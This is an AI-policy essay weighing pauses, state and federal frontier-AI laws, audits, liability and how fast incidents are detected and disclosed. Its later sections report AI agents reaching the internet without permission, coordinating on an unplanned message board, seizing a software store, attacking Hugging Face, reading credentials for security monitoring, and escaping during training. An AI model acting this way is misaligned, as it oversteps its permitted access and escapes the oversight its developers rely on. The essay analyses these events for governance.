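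An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that society would ideally never get evidence of an AI catastrophe. This is a good answer to people who demand proof of harm, but a weaker one to people who would accept a test result, since developers and evaluators can test for a dangerous capability before anybody uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system which pursued its task recklessly would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did fail in such a setting, and OpenAI then contained them. But the failure reached another company's working systems, so tests can catch reckless systems without causing harm only if developers run them safely.

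### Too early to learn much

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause then would have come too early, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the alignment of later models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

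Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, debated the timing of an AI pause in September 2023 (*Debate series*). According to *Pause For Thought*, one anonymous researcher at a major AI company wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when models became dangerous enough. A later pause gives researchers better models to study and doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing. It may also last longer, because visible danger makes companies and politicians more willing to stop.

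Amodei's argument is weaker against a pause meant to give governments time. *Pause For Thought* also describes a pause that would last until society had prepared socially and politically, and mentions David Manheim's proposal for a monitoring agency modelled on the US drug regulator. Officials could have started setting up such an agency, training inspectors and writing reporting rules in 2023, whatever researchers could learn from that year's models.

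Advocates of waiting also need to specify when the waiting should end, since researchers will nearly always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Grace (2026) objects in *AI pause* that developers and governments can't stop at the exact moment stopping becomes important, because slowing down takes time and the models keep improving meanwhile. She thinks that by the time everyone is confident that current models are dangerous, it is very late to begin slowing down.

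Amodei thinks researchers can now learn what they need from current models, so in 2026 his argument supports slowing down. Anyone who uses it to justify further waiting has to explain what researchers would learn from the next models that they can't learn from these. His judgment about 2023 is harder to assess, because nobody can test what a pause then would have done. He also has an interest in that judgment, since Anthropic has spent the intervening years building and selling the kind of models a pause would have delayed.

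### Outdated methods and large firms

A law has to use categories, and AI may soon stop fitting them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all uses of AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk. These uses range from automated decisions about people to reading the text on a scanned form. Another law might distinguish only between automated and human decisions. This would discourage newer methods in which a person supervises an AI system without approving each decision, because a company would face the same paperwork as if nobody supervised the system.

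Bad rules can also last a long time. Klonick mentions the cookie notices on many websites. People know that they don't work very well, but it is hard to build enough enthusiasm and agreement to replace them.

Karnofsky (2024) shares part of this worry in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, because every change to a law is a new political fight and even creating an agency is hard to reverse. But he points out that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, which is far too long to wait if AI keeps improving quickly. A company can publish a rough commitment, find its faults and revise it as often as it likes, much as it does with its products. Legislators could encourage this by requiring outside audits and leaving the details to the companies, or by setting up institutes that publish advice but can't enforce it.

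Karnofsky's compromise reduces the risk of getting stuck with bad rules, but it gives developers wide discretion. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Imposing duties early may also favour large firms. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A licensing requirement would be a bigger obstacle, because a small company couldn't compete at all without a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

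Lawmakers can solve much of this by exempting small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies with $500 million in revenue from AI, and to models trained on at least $100 million worth of computing. A company with that much revenue would spend 1% of it on the evaluation in the example. Casper and colleagues accept that spending is a poor measure of danger. But if the duty is only to register a model with the government, the worst result of a badly placed threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. The researchers also say the main developers have already promised to do much of what such rules would require. That makes the rules cheap for large companies, an advantage small competitors would complain about, so the exemption has to be generous enough to protect newcomers.

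### The cost of a false alarm

Grace writes that people who want to pause later often assume "pausing credit" is limited. If the public and the industry will tolerate a pause of only a few months, a government that uses those months on harmless models won't have them when models are dangerous. The public may also turn against AI safety in general if a pause costs a lot of money and no danger appears.

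The fight over SB 1047 provides some evidence for this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics of catastrophic risks organised in 2024, largely to oppose the bill. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments. An early attempt to regulate can therefore create organised opposition. Some political support remained in California, however, since Newsom signed a narrower disclosure law a year after his veto.

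Grace thinks that a first pause would make a second one more likely, because governments would already have built the systems for it and people who dislike AI but feel powerless would see that institutions can control it. Readers of her essay disagreed about whether the COVID-19 pandemic supports this. One thought the pandemic had improved scientific knowledge but made the public less willing to accept restrictions. Another said an early pause was about as likely to help a later one as to hurt it. That seems to be all anyone knows, so the risk of hurting a later pause is the weakest argument for waiting.

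The argument for waiting is stronger for a developer or country acting alone. If its closest competitor is four months behind, it can pause for about four months in total without losing its lead, and any time it uses on an early pause is unavailable for a later one. This argument doesn't apply to outside access, because access uses up no lead time and an evaluator who finds nothing wrong has not raised a false alarm.

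### Waiting while gathering information

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing knowledge.

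They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of them in full. The United States and the UK had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since added disclosure requirements.

Several people who oppose early limits agree with much of this. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. They say that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. Most of the same authors had written in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised the 2024 article for setting goals, such as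 a taxonomy of risks, that were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. They also found that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to industry.

| | What they support now | What they oppose or would postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers | Licences to build AI and bans on open-weight models |
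| Klonick | Incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders, security standards for internal tests | Kill switches as the main response |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Policies that produce evidence | Highly committal policy without strong evidence |

Developers hold most of the evidence regulators are waiting for and have a reason not to produce it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in emails, because a court may later read them. If a company doesn't have to record and report its problems, a government that waits for evidence lets the company decide how long the government waits.

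A person who is really waiting for evidence, and not just putting off a decision, can say what evidence would be enough, who should collect it and by when. Transformer makes a similar demand, and notes that the 2024 article's proposal to match conditions in society with policy responses closely resembles if-then commitments. Someone who names the evidence and the response in advance nearly agrees with those who want triggers.

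### Three assumptions about warnings

Waiting is a sensible policy only if somebody sees the warning, other people believe it, and there is still enough time to respond.

Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself and reported it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. A less capable victim might not have noticed. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents may go unreported even in Europe, where the law includes a duty to report. It mentions a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

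People who see the same warning may also disagree about what it means. Klonick describes three reactions to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's chief executive marvelled at what the models could do. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from AI, renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. Some security experts saw mainly a careless company. They all accepted that the attack had happened but reached different conclusions about policy. Companies with something to lose can prolong such disagreements. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

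*Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists, because they will need years to build institutions that can govern it. In a scenario imagined in Transformer, a law might take 24 months once a model crosses a dangerous threshold. If legislators had begun on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, they would finish in July 2028. The agents Amodei fears could take over the internet could arrive between March and September 2027, 10 to 16 months before the law. If Narayanan is right that the great changes will take decades, a two-year wait would do little harm. The disagreement about waiting is therefore largely about how fast AI will improve and spread.

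Governments can sometimes act much faster than that. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. OpenAI also delayed a release at the government's request. No new law was necessary, but Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who sees serious due process problems in using export controls this way. Narayanan and Kapoor also most want to avoid this kind of intervention. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may have to intervene this way, which they expect to be more burdensome and less effective.

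## The case for law instead of promises

The US government used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes, to force Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026. Supporters of legislation want companies to know in advance what the government may order, on what grounds, and how they can appeal. They also want the duties to bind every frontier developer, because one careless company can endanger the public whatever the others have promised.

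Suppose six developers promise the same safeguard, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is 53%. In practice, companies would probably break their promises around the same time, since one that drops a safeguard puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Companies can also break laws, but the state can enforce them.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's latest proposals by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams (2026). Amodei largely agrees, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

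### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The table separates what developers must do before any harm from what they must do after an incident.

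| Law | Owed before any harm | Owed after an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: a summary every three months of the risks from internal use | A report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
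| RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | To the public: a safety framework and reports on models. To the state: registration | A report to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | To the European Commission: notice of a systemic-risk model, documents, and access to the model on request. The developer must also test the model and reduce its risks | A report on serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

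SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to admit any. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Anthropic supported all three state laws, but none of them gives an outside evaluator a right to enter a company before 2028.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code. It doesn't have to wait for an accident, and it can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But developers' duties mainly concern models they place on the European market. These duties largely don't cover a model that OpenAI uses only in its own research, and the July attack came from an internal test.

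SB 53 has a different gap. It counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So whether OpenAI had to report the attack in California depended on how the company read that clause.

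The penalties also differ in size. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. The company could easily treat the $1 million fine as a business expense.

Two California bills concern the people who check AI developers' work, but neither would require developers to give them access. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, in its 2025 version, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence if sued for injury or damage.

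### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for frontier companies. The conservative opinion site Hot Air is hostile to the plan but summarises it in detail in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026):

1. Risk assessment. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents to the public and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
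2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also try to steal model weights and trade secrets, to check how well the company protects them. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, after following a defined procedure.
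3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give employee-like access to evaluators from the government or from organisations it licensed.
4. A speed limit. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". There would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety, security and alignment.
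5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards due at each. It could stop a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The fifth principle would turn if-then commitments into law and take the decision away from the developer. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Such a law would need an agency that can judge a model's capabilities, and he suggests CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement with their developers.

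The fourth principle deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei proposes a pause that would give researchers time to study each new model before it shaped the next one. He calls the pause a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction, as Shirin Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The responsible agency could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

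A 90-day wait would allow at most four steps a year in which each model helps to build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow six, even if training took no time. This limit would matter a great deal if AI could otherwise design a successor every week, but much less today, because a developer could keep using its previous model, whose waiting period had already ended and which would be only two or three months out of date. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and thinks nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

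A legislature would also have to define "significantly more capable", because a developer that released many small improvements might otherwise never trigger the wait. Embedded evaluators could check compliance by reading records of which models the company's researchers had used, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

### From the June proposal to a ban

Amodei asked for much less in June. Anthropic then proposed mandatory testing in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research) and giving the government power to block or reverse a release. It modeled the proposal on the US aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent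 evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar want to go much further than Amodei now does. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Sanders compares AI companies to a driver who is heading for a cliff and should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

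The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that has support in both parties.

| | Outside checks | When the government could stop a developer | AI that builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Tests by a qualified third party; at least one independent evaluator | Unacceptable risk from a released model | One of four areas for mandatory tests |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | Reports on risks from internal use |
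| Sanders and Casar, September | A new federal agency | Development stops at once, until the agency exists | Part of the definition of banned AI |
| Amodei, November | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Unacceptable risk, or missing safeguards, in training, internal use or release | A wait of 60 to 90 days |

The definition of superintelligence will probably be the hardest part of the ban to settle. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists some of the criteria in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026): the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. METR's findings suggest that current models already meet the first, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that some meet the second. If meeting one criterion were enough, the permanent ban would cover models already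 in use. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might not discover that its model was banned until it tried to shut the model down.

The bill avoids one weakness of Amodei's plan, its reliance on approving models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that this approach will fail because scientists can't reliably determine what a model might do later. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A general pause doesn't require anyone to judge individual models, but somebody would still have to decide when the new agency knew enough to let development resume.

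### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The most developed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day.

The first of two tiers in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check this every year. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer would have to publish a summary and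 a redacted copy. It would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which would include a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

The second tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which a compliance check alone doesn't show. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. It would also describe any material limits on its access.

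Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, which could tempt verifiers to be lenient. The licensing rules address this temptation. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Verifiers would apply a lenient test, accepting safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $1 trillion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would refuse that gamble.

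The bill lapses with the old Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. A law therefore probably needs Republican votes and the signature of a president who has so far preferred a voluntary accord. Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, and she may proceed without him.

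### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories besides Trump as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

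The accord calls for an outside auditor, a board committee, and an internal team that checks whether the company's own controls work. Those controls are meant in part to keep models from unintentionally hacking other systems. The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

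A company decides what its controls are meant to do, so an auditor could find that weak controls work exactly as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The clause on auditors also sets no deadline, minimum level of access or duty to publish. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

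Supporters of legislation can still use the accord. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and wrote that outside audits are critical whether or not anyone requires them. Those statements will make it harder for them to argue later that a legal duty to have an auditor is unreasonable. They could object to how much the auditor may see, which the accord doesn't specify.

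### How long a law takes

Congress may need several years to act on AI, as Anthropic warned in its June essay, and a law would then take more time to put into effect. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, its yearly audits would begin by March 2028. The government would have until late August 2027 to write the rules for verification organisations. If it licensed the first organisation six months later, the largest developers would have until February 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029.

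Legislators can shorten the wait before a law takes effect. SB 53 came into force about three months after Newsom signed it, because developers could publish documents without waiting for a new regulator. Congress could likewise start with incident reports and give existing evaluators temporary licences. Companies can provide voluntary access until the law takes effect, as long as they don't use it as an argument against the law.

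A statute can also become outdated. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought early rules would probably miss the most important risks, so it supported transparency laws first. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations, but only Congress could lower it. As better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, developers could build equally dangerous models below the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal handles this better, with a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on capabilities.

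### Who writes the rules

Hot Air accuses Amodei of seeking a law under which Anthropic's friends would audit its competitors. Some evaluators do have social ties to Anthropic. But the accusation is a better argument for strict licensing of evaluators than for leaving things as they are, since companies now choose their evaluators with no outside control.

The site also repeats a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress could burden smaller companies, because it defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use. The June proposal had the same threshold but applied only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. It would therefore burden few small companies.

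Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay, which makes his criticism more serious. He says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. A month later, Amodei asked for almost the opposite on both points. Bullock says people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake, but he doesn't find that plausible and predicts the company will keep opposing strong laws.

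Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. Legislators can use a company's knowledge without adopting its draft, and they should probably look most closely at the clauses on when the government may intervene. The FRONTIER Act, too, allows an emergency order only for an "imminent catastrophic risk".

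### Stronger state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can work as a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or as a floor, which removes only weaker rules. If Congress required an audit every two years, a ceiling would cancel Illinois's yearly audits, but a floor would leave them in place.

Technology companies have wanted a federal limit on state AI laws for some time. In June 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on such laws "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, and a few weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption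 of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the state laws described above. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would replace this restriction with a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei's November essay also calls for a federal minimum that states may exceed in most areas.

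Supporters of a single national standard are reasonably concerned about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That concern applies much more to general AI products than to frontier safety, where the duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to even a short ban on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

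Fiefia's experience shows that the federal government can stop a state law without pre-empting it. His bill to require safety plans and incident reports passed a Utah House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

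A federal floor would be hard to apply if a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits than Congress did, because a court would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall. Congress could avoid most such disputes by having courts compare each duty separately.

### Liability after the harm

People who dislike detailed safety rules often prefer to rely on courts. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal, combines transparency duties with a three-year halt to several kinds of state AI law. It leaves compensation for people harmed by AI to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to predict the harm.

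But a lawsuit normally follows an injury. The threat of being sued makes a company more careful beforehand, but only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion in damage, it could cover at most a tenth, so it would have too little reason to guard against the largest accidents. Liability also gives outsiders no way to inspect a company before something goes wrong.

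Amodei wants both safety rules and liability. He would keep existing liability, and following the rules would not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. The 2025 version of SB 813 would instead have given certified developers a defence. That would have encouraged companies to accept outside checks, but an injured person might have received nothing because a certifier had made a mistake.

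### One document for the law and another for the company

Companies can also obey a disclosure law without revealing how they make decisions. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has already written a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he regards as the company's real framework. He supports legal duties to assess risks but doubts that anyone could write ones that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

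A company can have two documents without being dishonest. If a breach costs $1 million, a lawyer will advise the company to promise only what it is sure to deliver, and the company may hold itself to a higher standard in private. But the state can enforce only the weaker document, and the company can change the stronger one whenever it likes.

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would not solve this, because the auditor would compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer had published to comply with the law. The government's minimum requirements for frameworks would help if they were specific. For the largest developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate, whatever document they appeared in. Congress could require developers to give the verifier every internal policy on the same subject, so that it could report any differences.

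## Does a warning come in time, and is it acted on?

Incident-reporting laws and draft treaties are useful only if somebody notices the danger while there is still time to use them. The time between a dangerous event and an effective response has four parts:

1. From event to detection. Someone notices that a model has done something it shouldn't.
2. From detection to disclosure. The people who could act on the news hear about it, including victims, governments and other developers.
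3. From disclosure to decision. A developer or government chooses a response.
4. From decision to a working measure. This is the lead time, which can be years for new inspection tools.

Waiting for a warning is safe only if all four stages are complete before the first severe harm. A developer can skip some stages because it may stop a model before telling anyone, but a government that depends on the developer for information has to go through all four.

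The table shows how long the intervals were in 2026. The dates for the first three cases come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment by Anthropic.

| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | First decision to stop something | Working measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
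| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July (2 days); OpenAI on 19 July (8 days) | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July (2 days after its alert) | 19 July (same day as the alert) | 28 August, when OpenAI's largest run resumed under new rules (40 days) |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July (about 12 to 16 weeks) | To the victims on 27 July (3 days); to the public on 30 July (6 days) | 23 July (same day) | By 31 August (at most 39 days) |
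| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | August (6 to 8 months) | September | Covered by the July decision | Covered by the same measures |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | To the government on 10 September (84 days after the event) | Unknown | Unknown |
| An OpenAI agent escapes during training | 20 September | By 25 September (at most 5 days) | By 25 September | By 25 September | No date set |

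### The signs before the July attack

OpenAI's response looks fast partly because it is timed from 11 July, when its agents had already been behaving in similar ways for two months. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Others began to answer, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not intended. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, agents used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the unauthorized internet access.

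A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were communicating through the board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

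OpenAI therefore detected the behaviour early, and most of the delay came afterwards. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance, even though other employees had seen it. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

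Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of the signs it missed. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, two of the investigators working for METR and one for Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, but their scope did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's account is credible because it is embarrassing to the company, but nobody else can say whether it is complete.

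Even a few hours' delay made a difference. OpenAI's staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had mostly relied on automated reviews of samples of its test records after the tests had finished, so nobody was looking for breaches as they happened. When it searched 141,006 test runs in July, it found three breaches within two days. The search missed a group of records, and Anthropic discovered the fourth breach only in August, as a result of assembling material for an outside review that METR had not yet started. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

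Victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. Hugging Face caught its attackers, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

### Who hears about it, and when

One company's disclosure can lead another to detect incidents of its own. OpenAI's admission of its part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. If OpenAI had published what its staff saw on 26 May, other developers would have had a reason to search their records eight weeks sooner. Its staff may not have thought one agent's odd messages worth publishing, which is a good argument for a rule, set in advance, on what to publish.

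Disclosure was fastest when the news was already coming out. Hugging Face had described the attack publicly, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company told law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once it found that the agents were its own. The Australian government did not learn for 84 days that someone had got into its Medicare portal. Anthropic is a partial exception. It published within six days although its victims knew nothing, but OpenAI's admission had made its own much easier.

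Other warnings may never have become public. A letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who suggest that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and that it had taken steps to cut off the agents' access. The senator asked when the company had learned of such cases and why it had not disclosed them. The letter doesn't prove the researchers' claim, but if they are right, OpenAI had one more reason to stop its tests before the July attack.

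### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI described its summer pauses in August and in another post on 1 September, and Anthropic described its own on 31 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
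|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests, after the crash of 4 July | Until 7 July | The tests, with some access routes closed |
| OpenAI | The research model mainly responsible for the attack, and models derived from it | From 25 July | Nothing automatically; each use needs a review |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Smaller runs first, under stricter controls |
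| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run itself, though some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests | "Briefly", from 23 July | The tests, with live monitoring |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners | From 23 July; over by 31 August | The tests, under new rules for partners |
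| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most of them; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September | No date set |

The two companies drew different general conclusions from similar events. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused training. Anthropic had also interrupted some of its training that summer, so the companies' actions were more alike than their statements.

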